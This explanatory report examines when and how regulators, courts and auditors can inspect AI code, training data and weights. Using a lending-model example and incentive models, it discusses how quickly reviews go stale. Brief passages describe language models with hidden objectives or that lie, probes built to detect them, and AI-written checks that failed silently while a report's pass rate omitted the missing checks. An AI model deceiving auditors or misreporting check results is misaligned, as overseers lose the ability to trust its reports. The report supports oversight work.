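# When Overseers Should See AI Source Code and Training Data

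## The three points at which overseers can look

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) hold most of the evidence about why their systems behave as they do, including the instructions their engineers wrote, the examples the systems learned from and the results of internal tests. Regulators, courts and outside auditors sometimes need to see that evidence. This report calls them overseers, a term that covers anyone outside the developer who checks its work with some authority.

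An overseer may have continuous access, either by receiving a steady flow of material or by having the right to look at any time. It may carry out a one-off inspection, limited to one stated version, either before release or when an authority asks. Or it may conduct an after-the-fact review, prompted by harm, a complaint, a lawsuit or a suspected offence. Other industries have long used all three. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at operating nuclear power plants, building inspectors visit new houses before anyone moves in, and air-crash investigators open the flight recorder after a crash.

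### One model, from data to updates

A company that wants a model to decide who gets a loan might start by gathering ten years of past loans, with each borrower's finances and whether the borrower repaid. Someone decides which records to drop and whether to keep postcodes. Engineers then train the model with a program that goes through the records repeatedly, adjusting numbers inside the model until its predictions come close to what borrowers did. They test the model on loans they held back, and perhaps on an invented recession. If management is satisfied, the company releases the model and starts using it on real applicants. A few months later, the company might retrain the model on newer loans, fix a bug and release it again. The developer of a large chatbot goes through much the same stages, with text in place of loan records and more rounds of training.

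An overseer with continuous access could follow the work from data gathering onwards. If it had enough staff, it could see the records the company dropped, the versions that failed their tests and the most recent updates.

A one-off inspection might happen in the month before release. The overseer would get the code, data and test results for version 1.0. It might never hear about abandoned versions unless it asked, and its findings would not automatically hold for version 1.1. An authority can also decide to inspect whatever version is in use after release. This still counts as a one-off inspection, because it does not require a complaint or harm to have occurred.

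Now suppose that two years pass and a group of rejected applicants sues. Unlike any earlier overseer, a reviewer at this point knows whom the model turned down. But the reviewer depends on what the company kept. If engineers overwrote version 1.0 when they retrained it, the model that made the disputed decisions may no longer exist.

Real projects don't fit this timeline neatly. A lender might try its model on one applicant in fifty before a full launch, which could count as either testing or release. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess warn in *Regulating Algorithms* (2025) that repeated rounds of small-scale testing make it harder to separate development from deployment, which complicates any check meant to happen before the system affects people.

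### Source code, training data and weights

Source code is the human-readable text that engineers write. At the lender, it includes the programs that clean the loan records, train the model, and run the finished model on each application, as well as the tests. The training data are the past loans and the records of how the company gathered and filtered them. The model weights are the numbers that training produces. They determine what the model does, and engineers do not write them by hand.

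In older software, a reader could often find the decision in the code, such as a line that rejects every applicant who earns less than a set amount. A trained model usually has no such line. In a simple case, the code that runs it multiplies the applicant's details by the weights and adds up the results. The same code could approve different people if the weights were different.

In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare four things a developer could give an auditor: the training data, a description of the training procedure, the untrained model (its structure before it has learned anything) and the trained model. None of the first three alone determines how the trained model behaves. The same procedure can produce very different models depending on the data and the starting values of the weights, and the same dataset can produce a hiring model that discriminates or one that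 doesn't. With the trained model, the auditor can try inputs and record the outputs. Cen and colleagues liken this to crash-testing a car, and they liken full access to the model, including its weights, to inspecting every component as well.

Twitter published the code of its recommendation algorithm, which showed that the system drew half of a user's content from accounts the user followed and half from other accounts. Such information would help an outsider catch a company making false claims about its system's design, but it would not let anyone work out how the trained system treated a particular user's posts.

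Behaviour that nobody intended is more troubling. Amazon abandoned an AI recruiting tool after the model reproduced the gender bias in the company's past hiring decisions. *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (Yoo, 2024) uses this case to show how bias can come from the data. Such effects arise from how an algorithm and its data combine, and Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, call them "very likely to be unidentifiable from a review of the code".

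According to *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence*, publishing the source code of AI software may add little or nothing to anyone's understanding. That seems too pessimistic for a reviewer with a specific question. Yoo notes that code can at least reveal whether an algorithm uses race, gender or religion directly. The reviewer still needs the data to interpret that finding, since engineers sometimes include a sensitive variable to correct for bias in the examples.

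Access to the trained model also has limits. Cen and colleagues think it lets an auditor determine without ambiguity how a model would behave under different conditions. This is more plausible for a loan model with thirty inputs than for a chatbot that takes any text, because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the chatbot's possible inputs. Nor can an auditor learn from testing the finished model who chose the data or why, which is often what a person contesting a decision wants to know.

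### Who the overseers are and what they can demand

A regulator gets its powers from statute, so what it can demand varies by country and industry. Typically it can require documents and answers, and penalise a refusal. Some regulators can also withhold permission to sell. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, can request access to a model and its source code. For some high-risk systems, the Act also relies on "notified bodies", independent assessors that national authorities designate. A notified body's main power is to withhold its certificate, and Gillis and colleagues point out that this may stop a project from going further.

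An appointed expert does the technical work for a regulator that lacks the staff or skills. British financial regulators, for instance, can make a bank pay for a report by a "skilled person". The expert relies on the regulator's authority, so a company that withholds a file from the expert will have to answer to the regulator.

Private auditors have only the rights their contract gives them, though these can be generous. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Longpre et al., 2026) examines arrangements in which outside evaluators work within a developer for a period, with access close to an employee's. The developer may also agree to a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. But a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sign.

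In mathbabe's *black box auditing is fine* (2024), a practising auditor of algorithms describes working with private clients, who provide the data or follow the auditor's instructions, and with regulators and enforcement agencies, which "insist on" getting data from the companies. The auditor prefers to use all the available historical records because, unlike invented test cases, they show how a system treated actual people. This kind of audit is possible only after the system has been used on people.

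In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over material relevant to the dispute. Experts for the court or the parties then examine it, often under strict confidentiality terms. In March 2026, a US federal court ordered the health insurer UnitedHealth to produce internal documents about its AI tool. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* opens a discussion of secrecy with this case. A court expert's view is narrow because the company normally keeps material irrelevant to the claims.

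Prosecutors have the most forceful tools. They can use subpoenas and, with a judge's approval, search warrants that let investigators seize computers without the developer's cooperation. But they first need grounds to suspect an offence. When an overseer can look therefore depends largely on what kind of overseer it is. Prosecutors and court experts nearly always arrive late, private auditors come when the developer invites them, and only a regulator with the right statute can choose when to look.

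### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

Suppose the law forbids the lender to use an applicant's religion as an input. The rule governs a choice that the company makes before training. A regulator could check compliance then, by asking for the list of planned inputs before it grants a licence. It could check the model's documentation just before release. Or it could wait, perhaps for years, and inspect the files only when the model's rejection rate for members of one faith is unusually high.

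Gillis and colleagues use "rule timing" for the stage a rule governs and "scrutiny timing" for when someone assesses compliance. Scrutiny cannot come before the stage the rule governs, which leaves six workable combinations. The table applies them to the lender.

| What the rule governs | Check before training | Check before release | Check after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data that the lender may use | Regulator reviews the planned inputs before granting a licence | Assessor verifies the inputs that the lender really used | Investigator examines the inputs after harm |
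| The trained model | Impossible, as no model exists yet | Regulator reviews an account of the weights or a stress test | Reviewer asks whether bad training caused unequal results |
| The results for real applicants | Impossible | Impossible | Regulator compares results across groups |

The stage of development a rule covers can differ from the time when overseers check compliance, though people who argue about whether to regulate AI "before or after" harm often confuse the two. A strict rule about training data doesn't require anyone to inspect the data in advance. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, for example, sets quality standards for the datasets behind high-risk systems, such as relevance and representativeness. Under Article 79, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products already on sale, can evaluate a deployed system against the Act's obligations, including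 those covering much earlier stages.

A regulator can also make one check depend on another. It might watch only the lender's results, which are fairly easy to measure, and demand the training data if the results look wrong. Disparate impact, a doctrine of US discrimination law, often works like this. If an employer's screening tool selects men at a higher rate than women, the unequal result triggers the inquiry. The court then mainly asks whether the employer had a business justification for the policy that produced it. To answer that, the court has to examine the development stage, asking, for instance, whether the designers meant the tool to predict job performance.

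This requires fewer inspections (Gillis and colleagues build a formal model of the costs), but harm can spread while the regulator waits for a signal. The early evidence may also be gone by the time someone wants it, because a developer with no duty to preserve old datasets may well have deleted them.

Sometimes even a check before release comes too late. Collecting and storing highly sensitive data, such as biometric records, already creates a risk. Gillis and colleagues cite this risk and the fear that someone might steal the model as reasons to check compliance before development begins.

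The check between training and release has no close equivalent for human decisions. A loan officer's policy is seldom written out in full before the first customer applies, so a regulator can set crude rules in advance or examine the officer's record afterwards. A trained model is a complete mathematical object before it decides anything, so an overseer can test it under controlled conditions. The overseer cannot test what the lender's eventual losses will be, because they depend partly on who applies and on the state of the economy, neither of which is in the model.

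### How deep, to whom and how soon

The idea that disclosure can vary in speed as well as depth predates current AI law. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), US law professor Frank Pasquale wrote about the secret scoring and ranking methods of internet and finance companies. A "black box" here is a system whose inner workings are hidden from the people it affects. Pasquale described disclosure as varying in how much a company must reveal, to whom, and how quickly. The possibilities range from a cursory look by a few outside experts after years of delay to immediate, full disclosure to the public, and most workable arrangements fall somewhere in between.

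How much is disclosed, when, and to whom can vary independently. The evaluators whom Longpre et al. describe may see a great deal early on while the public learns almost nothing, because one possible clause lets the developer block publication of the findings as long as the purpose and dates of the engagement become public. Documents in a lawsuit, by contrast, can surface years late but reach a wide audience if they enter the public record.

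Pasquale did not think that turning up all three settings would be enough. When a company responds to scrutiny with complexity that nobody can follow, disclosure becomes "an empty gesture". But in a 2016 post for the LSE, he argued that outsiders can still inspect the data that go into a computation even when the computation itself can't be understood.

More recent work uses the settings to test companies' reasons for refusing access. Developers commonly object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that such worries can be real but argue that they can also mask self-interest. They propose varying the form of disclosure, which can be "staged, partial, mediated, or audience-segmented", and conclude that far less secrecy is justifiable when those options are available.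 The lender, for example, might show its loan records to one expert under a duty of confidence before release and publish a summary later. The argument is weaker when the developer offers delayed disclosure, because a competitor learns less from a three-year-old model but an overseer may also see it too late to prevent harm.

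## What code and training data reveal, and how quickly a review goes out of date

Reviewers can use a developer's source code, training data, training records and weights to answer different questions, and each of these changes at its own speed. The right file can show whether a given version of the lender's model took religion as an input, and that finding will stay true for that version. But any update can change how fairly the model treats applicants, so reviewers need to check fairness again each time.

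### Source code

A reviewer can learn from code what a program takes in, what it can put out and where it makes exceptions. At the lender, a reviewer could see that the data-cleaning program deletes the religion column before training, or that a filter for duplicate records exists. The reviewer could not tell from the code whether anyone ran the filter, or how the trained model will treat an applicant unlike any in the loan records.

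*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. One reason it gives is that readers miss errors. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read, yet it went unnoticed for two years. The best commercial tools for finding such errors missed it too. Code's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, so the same line can do something quite different with another version of a shared library. And a disclosed rule doesn't prove that the company applied it to a particular person. British reviewers of Huawei's telecoms equipment ran into this kind of gap when they could not match the code they had read to the code running in networks.

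Mathematics also limits what a review of code can establish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to any nontrivial property of a program's behaviour, so no automatic procedure can always tell whether a program has a property such as "never approves an applicant under 18". The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove properties of a particular program they designed for that purpose, as some makers of aircraft software do. Kroll and colleagues conclude that developers should design systems from the start so that they can be checked later.

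Reading code and running it works better than doing either alone. If the code shows that a program treats every income below £20,000 identically, one test case covers them all. This shortcut mostly doesn't work for a large neural network.

An overseer can check some things without seeing the code. Kroll and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that let a company prove it applied one fixed rule to everybody while keeping the rule secret. Newer statistical methods can also help. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) explains a system's decisions from its past inputs and outputs. Its method repeatedly hides random pieces of information about each case and learns how much the remaining pieces help to predict what the system decided. The paper applies this method to a résumé filter built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, whose weights are secret. But what predicts a decision may not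 have caused it. Religion might predict rejection at the lender even if the model never received it, because religion can correlate with postcode, and an overseer would need another source, such as the code, to tell whether the model received it.

The Heartbleed part of the argument is weaker than it was. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses an AI model to look for security flaws, has found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and other software. But even a far better reader of code would not find a lending rule that exists only in the weights, or prove which version decided a case.

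### Training data and training records

To find out whether a developer copied a particular book, an inspector with the training data can search for it directly, although a plain search for matching strings will miss a translation or a close paraphrase. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why testing the finished model is a poor substitute. A model can retain a text that it never reproduces on request. It can also complete a passage word for word when that passage was not in its training data, by combining fragments of other texts.

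The data can also show whether the lender's records include enough applicants from a minority group and, as Cen and colleagues note, whether the company cleaned the records. But Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is not sufficient for an unbiased model, nor is it necessary, since engineers can give scarce examples extra weight during training.

An inspector may reasonably doubt that the disclosed dataset is the one the developer used to train the model. One way to check is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to text in the dataset and to similar text from outside it. Checking that the developer left nothing out is much harder, because the inspector doesn't know what to look for.

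Training records can narrow that doubt. These logs and notes show which dataset went into each training run, which filters the engineers switched on, what goal they set for the model and which versions they abandoned. An overseer can use them to establish whether a filter ran and to help trace bad behaviour to its cause, but not to predict how the model will act in a new situation. Cen and colleagues warn that details of the training procedure are more likely to expose trade secrets than the training data or the model itself. Kroll and colleagues note that someone can rewrite a log to show events that never happened, so an overseer needs some reason to think it is original, such as an early cryptographic commitment.

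### Public summaries and real access to the data

Few outsiders will see a large developer's dataset, but the EU AI Act entitles them to a summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for all providers of general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must give the size of each type of content in broad ranges and list its large public datasets. It must also name its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), state when they ran, and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

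Such a list leaves out 90% of the domains, so it probably includes a national newspaper but not a poet's small website. The poet can't tell from the omission whether the site was in the training data.

Shen and colleagues rank disclosures by how much of the data they open up. The lowest level is written documentation, which includes the EU summary. The next is a membership query, which tells someone whether the dataset contains a specific document. The two highest levels are access to a sample and access to the full dataset. The poet needs a membership query, but Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires one. Someone who wants to know whether the data represent a whole population needs a large random sample or the full dataset.

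They call this mismatch between a policy's goal and the disclosure it requires the "specification gap", one of three fallacies they find in data-transparency policy. Another is the "enforcement gap", in which lawmakers require a disclosure without ensuring that anyone checks it. They compare this to US food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, but federal agencies later stopped random sampling. California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data, doesn't assign enforcement to any particular agency. It would probably be enforced through the state's general unfair competition law, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The third fallacy, the "impact gap", is the assumption that disclosure will change what companies do.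 Customers can't punish a developer for training on copyrighted work if every good model has trained on it.

Europe has done more about enforcement. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to publish a summary of its training data. But checking that a summary is true still requires closer access to the data. Shen and colleagues think most of the high-level statistics in such documents are too general for anyone to verify by testing the model.

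The summary can also lag behind the model. A provider must publish it by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the provider then trains the model on further data that affect the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a materially significant difference. A provider that adds a little data and releases a new version every week could release about 26 versions between updates and still comply. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a first summary, and they may omit information they can no longer retrieve if they disclose and justify the gap.

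### What access to the model adds

When an audit examines how a model behaves, the debate is over how much access the auditor should have to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, which only lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. In an exercise that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. Because the first team had both the weights and the data, the exercise doesn't show which made the difference. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe both works in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and ask whether an auditor could make up for less access with more testing.

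Their framework replaces the human auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, which they train to do one audit task. They vary three resources:

- access, which starts with the model's bare output, then adds its numerical confidence, and then its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output, beginning with the layer nearest the output;
- data, which here means the number of queries or transcripts the probe gets, and has nothing to do with the model's training data;
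- compute, which they measure by the size of the probe.

For every combination of the three resources, they record the best score any of their probe designs achieves. Combinations with equal scores form a curve that shows how much of one resource makes up for a shortage of another. Since someone might design a better probe, each score is a lower limit on what an auditor could do with those resources.

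Goyal and colleagues tried this on three tasks. For the first, they trained 1,650 small classifiers and used the probe to estimate each one's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. For the second, they used the probe with 1,500 small classifiers to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. For the third, they used it to detect lies told by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the fairness results as changes in average error and the other results as AUROC scores. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random dishonest answer above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

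| Task | More access | More queries or transcripts | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, given a fairly large probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Spotting substituted answers | Score starts at 0.50; confidence adds 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first 0.05 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
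| Spotting lies | One hidden layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

The fairness result makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them. Substituted answers are harder to detect this way because a false "yes" looks exactly like a true one, and the probe did no better than guessing no matter how many yes-or-no answers it used. It is harder to fake several layers of internal calculations that fit the claimed input.

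Goyal and colleagues looked for a trade-off between access and data, and lie detection shows some of it. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With both 3,000 transcripts and a hidden layer, it scored 0.98. But these scores were for the kind of lies it had trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds, and for some kinds extra access made the probe worse. A regulator that required access to hidden layers because of the scores on familiar lies might get a probe that detects those lies well but does much worse on new ones.

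These experiments support the point that the right access depends on the question. They don't measure the value of access to source code, training data or weights, because Goyal and colleagues varied none of these, and two of the three tasks used tiny models with five inputs. If a company refuses deeper access to a lending model, an overseer could use the results to argue for more queries, but only if it already trusts that the answers come from that model.

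### How fast each item goes stale

Engineers at an active developer may change the source code every day. The training data change whenever the company gathers more or filters them differently, but this affects the model only after the company retrains it. The weights stay fixed between training runs, and a new run can change many of them at once. Some systems learn from each case they handle, so any disclosure of their decision rule is immediately obsolete, as Kroll and colleagues observe. Records of a finished training run don't go out of date, because they describe a past event, but the company may lose or delete them.

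If the lender releases a new version every week, an annual inspection covers only one version in 52. The inspection is more useful than that fraction suggests, because successive versions share most of their code. If each release rewrote a random 1% of the lines, about 59% of the code the inspector read would still be there a year later (0.99^52). A finding about the weights, however, might no longer hold after the first retraining.

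Short-lived faults are the bigger problem. Suppose a release introduces a fault, the lender removes it *d* weeks later, and inspections take place every *T* weeks at times unrelated to the fault. The chance that an inspection takes place while the fault is present is *d*/*T*, or 100% if *d* is at least as long as *T*. For a four-week fault, that chance is 8% with annual inspections and 31% with quarterly ones. The overseer is guaranteed an opportunity to see the fault only if inspections take place at least every four weeks. Even then, the inspector has to notice it, and the applicants whom the faulty version rejected stay rejected in the meantime.

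### Code written faster than people can read it

More frequent inspection is harder to arrange when the amount of code is growing, and at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, it is growing very quickly. The company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the company's stock-market filing, gives the share as 90% by October. The two figures may differ partly because they count different code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leadership had already put the total above 90% with scripts and experimental code included.

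At eight times the output per engineer, an overseer that needed four people in 2024 would have needed 32 by mid-2026 to read the same number of engineers' code at the same depth. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but a reviewer has to read all of them.

Anthropic is an extreme case, but not the only one. A separate Anthropic analysis found that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, that show activity by AI coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting such agents.

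AI could do the reading. HotHardware reports that Anthropic already runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change, and some people regard human review as a bottleneck. Unlike people, AI reviewers can keep up with the pace at which AI writes code, and the Glasswing figures suggest that they find real faults.

Ferris and Bonilla studied a person with no formal training in software engineering who relied heavily on AI agents, using some to build a working platform for a healthcare practice and others to review the code. Ferris and Bonilla found that the platform's accumulated checks covered 69 of 84 items from outside security standards, but several of the checks had failed without anyone noticing at first. One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so missing checks were left out of the total.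 Monitors confirmed that steps in a backup had happened without establishing that a usable backup existed.

This is a single project, and its failures came as much from badly designed checks as from AI. Still, it suggests that an overseer should first ask for evidence that an AI reviewer ran and a list of what it skipped. The operator of the healthcare platform also recreated known faults to see whether the tests would catch them, and an overseer could likewise put known faults in the code it gives to an AI reviewer.

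Making AI review independent is harder. In the case study, the reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the reviewers may share its blind spots. Accepting a report from a developer's own AI reviewer is much the same as accepting the developer's word. An overseer would do better to run a different company's model on the code, if the developer allows it. AI reviewers therefore offset much of the growth in volume, but less of the growth in what an overseer has to take on trust.

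### Matching the frequency of review to the rate of change

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose using several schedules at once, since no single one suits all this material. The paper covers outside audits of "frontier" developers, whose models are no more than a year behind the best. They warn that a conclusion that was accurate when auditors reached it can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

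Under their proposal, auditors would regularly examine in depth the parts of a company that change slowly, such as its governance and safety culture. Major technical changes and serious incidents would each trigger a review. Automated tools would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, including how the model responds to queries and whether someone has altered its settings. Each finding would state the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically if one of them failed. At the lender, an auditor might certify version 1.0 on condition that the lender doesn't retrain it on loans from a new country. Retraining it on those loans would end the certificate, even if the next annual visit were months away.

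The proposal fits the evidence on what each item can reveal. Behaviour changes fastest, and an overseer can watch much of it without holding the source code, so continuous monitoring need not involve continuous access to code. A major release is a sensible time to open the code and data, because earlier findings are most likely to be out of date then. But Goyal and colleagues found that monitoring outputs alone can't reliably reveal that a developer is passing off one response as another, so occasional checks inside the model would also be needed.

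The triggers also need careful definition. If every weekly release counts as a major change, event-triggered review becomes continuous in practice and needs as many staff as continuous review. Otherwise, someone has to decide which releases count, and a developer in a hurry has an incentive to call its latest change minor. Many small changes can also add up to a very different model without any of them triggering a review.

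## How timing changes incentives and costs

A developer that knows when an overseer will look can plan around the date, and one that expects no check until something goes wrong may take more risks. This account has so far left out such behavior by treating faults as accidents that come and go regardless of when inspections happen. Economists study it with simple models in which a company does whatever pays best, given its chance of getting caught.

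Gillis and colleagues built such a model to go with their distinction between rule timing and scrutiny timing. It has one lender, one regulator and one release. They made up the numbers to illustrate the argument, so the comparisons matter more than the amounts.

### One lender and three policies

The lender chooses among three lending policies. The risky policy gives credit to many borrowers, and the conservative one only to very safe borrowers. The third, "imprecise", adds pointless noise to the decisions, and neither side wants it. After the release, the economy turns out to be stable or unstable. The regulator's scores in the table show how good it considers each result, including the harm to borrowers who can't repay.

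| Policy | Lender's profit if stable | Lender's profit if unstable | Regulator's score if stable | Regulator's score if unstable | Visible outcome (stable / unstable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 | Great / bad |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Good / good |
| Imprecise | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Bad / bad |

Before choosing, the lender gets a clue about the economy from its training data. With probability 3/4 the data look promising, and the economy then has a 2/3 chance of being stable. With probability 1/4 the data contain a clear warning, and the economy is then certain to be unstable.

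The lender earns more from the risky policy in either economy. When the data look promising, the regulator also prefers the risky policy, because it has an expected score of 3 (2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 1) and the conservative policy scores 2. The lender and regulator disagree only after a warning, when the risky policy scores −1 for the regulator. The regulator therefore wants the lender to heed warnings without becoming too cautious the rest of the time.

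### Five ways to regulate the lender

Without a rule, the lender always picks the risky policy. The two economies are equally likely overall (3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2), so the regulator's average score is 2 and the lender's average profit is 4.

The regulator could instead ban the risky policy before training starts. Gillis and colleagues assume that checking compliance with such a ban costs nothing. Under the ban, the regulator scores 2 whatever happens. The ban prevents the bad outcomes but also rules out the great ones, and with these numbers the two effects cancel out.

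Under the third regime, the regulator ignores the model and looks only at results. If the outcome is bad, it cuts the lender's profit to −6, for instance by shutting it out of future business. This penalty makes the lender too cautious. Even with promising data, the risky policy brings an average profit of 2 (2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 6), while the conservative policy brings 3 (2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1). The lender therefore always chooses the conservative policy, and the regulator scores 2 again.

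In the fourth regime, the regulator conducts an audit before release. It pays a cost *c* to examine the model and the training data, and allows the risky policy only if the data look promising. Before subtracting *c*, the regulator scores 3 in three-quarters of cases and 2 in the rest, so its average score is 2.75 minus *c*. This beats the score of 2 as long as *c* is below 0.75.

In the fifth regime, the regulator checks the outcome first, which costs nothing in this example, and pays for an audit only if the outcome is bad. If the audit shows that the lender ignored a warning, the regulator cuts the lender's profit to −6. Ignoring a warning always leads to a bad outcome and therefore an audit, so a lender that sees a warning prefers the conservative policy, which earns it a profit of 1. Bad outcomes still occur one time in four (3/4 × 1/3), because promising data sometimes precede an unstable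 economy. The regulator's average score is therefore 2.75 − *c*/4, and the arrangement is worthwhile for any *c* below 3.

| What the regulator does | Regulator's average score | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 |
| Bans the risky policy | 2 | 2.5 |
| Cuts profit to −6 after any bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audits before release | 2.75 − *c* | 3.75 |
| Audits only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

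In the last row, the threat works, so every audit the regulator pays for clears the lender. A regulator short of money would be tempted to skip these audits, and once lenders expected that, they would stop heeding warnings. Gillis and colleagues assume that the regulator commits to its policy in advance and leave weaker commitment to later work.

### A milder penalty can replace the audit

The penalty failed in this example because it was too harsh. Suppose the regulator cuts the lender's profit after a bad outcome to 0 instead of −6. With promising data, the risky policy now brings 4 on average, which beats the conservative policy's 3. After a warning, the risky policy brings 0, which is worse than the conservative policy's 1. The lender therefore makes the choices the regulator wants, and the regulator scores the full 2.75 without auditing anyone. Any penalty that leaves the lender with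 a profit between −3 and 1 after a bad outcome has this effect.

So the example doesn't show that a regulator needs to look inside the model. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that the milder penalty works here but argue that it can fail if the warning is less reliable. Suppose the economy still has a 40% chance of being stable after a warning. Even with the penalty, the risky policy then brings the lender 2.4 on average and the conservative policy brings 2.2, so the lender ignores the warning. The regulator would still prefer the conservative policy, by 2 to 1.4. A somewhat harsher penalty would fix this, unless limited liability prevents the lender's profit from falling below 0.

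An outcome penalty also punishes bad luck. Even a lender that does everything right pays it in a quarter of cases, which lowers its average profit from 3.75 to 3.25. And the regulator has to know enough about the lender's profits and prospects to set a penalty that is neither too mild nor too harsh. With unlimited penalties and perfect information, the regulator could in principle charge the lender the difference between the lender's profit and the regulator's own score in each situation, so that the lender would want whatever the regulator wants.

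Looking only at outcomes is most attractive when the training data closely resemble the data the model is later used on, because a bad result is then good evidence that the lender made a bad choice. The more outcomes depend on luck, the more the regulator gains from seeing what the lender knew when it chose.

### When the evidence may be gone

In the fifth regime, the late audit finds everything an early audit would have found. Gillis and colleagues don't test this strong assumption in their chapter, but their payoffs make it easy to do so. Suppose the evidence that the lender ignored a warning survives until the audit with probability *r*, and that the lender keeps its profit if the evidence is gone. After a warning, the risky policy then brings −6 with probability *r* and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2 − 8*r*. The conservative policy brings 1, so the audit deters the lender only if *r*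 is greater than 1/8. If the penalty can't push profit below 0, the risky policy's average is 2 − 2*r*, and *r* must be greater than 1/2.

Below the threshold, the arrangement is worse than having no rule. The lender ignores every warning, half of all releases turn out badly, and the regulator pays for an audit each time, so its score falls to 2 − *c*/2.

Reaching one in eight may be harder than it seems, because the lender has a good deal of control over *r*. It knows whether it ignored a warning, and the expense of storing old training data gives it an ordinary reason to delete them. The auditor also has to recognise the problem in whatever evidence survives. If the evidence survives half the time and the auditor recognises the problem in a fifth of those cases, the effective value of *r* is 1/10, which is too low for even the harsh penalty to deter the lender.

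A regulator could treat missing evidence as proof of guilt, which would remove the reason to delete it, but a careful lender can also lose files. With a penalty of −6 for missing evidence, a lender with promising data would get an average payoff of 2 + 8*r*/3 from the risky policy, so it would choose the safe policy unless *r* were above 3/8. The rule works best where keeping good records is easy.

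### Random checks

A regulator can audit releases at random instead of auditing everyone or waiting for a bad outcome. The standard tool for analysing this is the inspection game, a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and someone who may be breaking the rules.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses the example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who doesn't buy a ticket saves the fare but has to pay a fine if an inspector comes by. Dodging the fare stops being worthwhile once the probability of a check times the fine exceeds the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors would need to check just over 5% of passengers.

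The same reasoning applies to the lender, whose profit rises from 1 to 2 if it ignores a warning and falls from 2 to −6 if it is caught. The gain is 1 and the loss is 8, so audits deter the lender if their probability is above 1/8. Gillis and colleagues mention random audits only as a possible extension. With their numbers, a regulator that audited just over one release in eight and punished what it found would score about 2.75 − *c*/8, which is better than it would score by auditing every bad outcome.

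Random checks also face the commitment problem. If every passenger paid, the transport company would have no financial reason to employ inspectors, and without inspectors people would stop paying. In the equilibrium of Avenhaus's game, a few passengers dodge the fare, just enough for their fines to cover the cost of the checks. An inspector can do better by announcing a strategy and sticking to it. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), calls this leadership. An AI regulator might do this by publishing an audit rate and giving the audits their own budget, so that a run of clean results doesn't end the programme.

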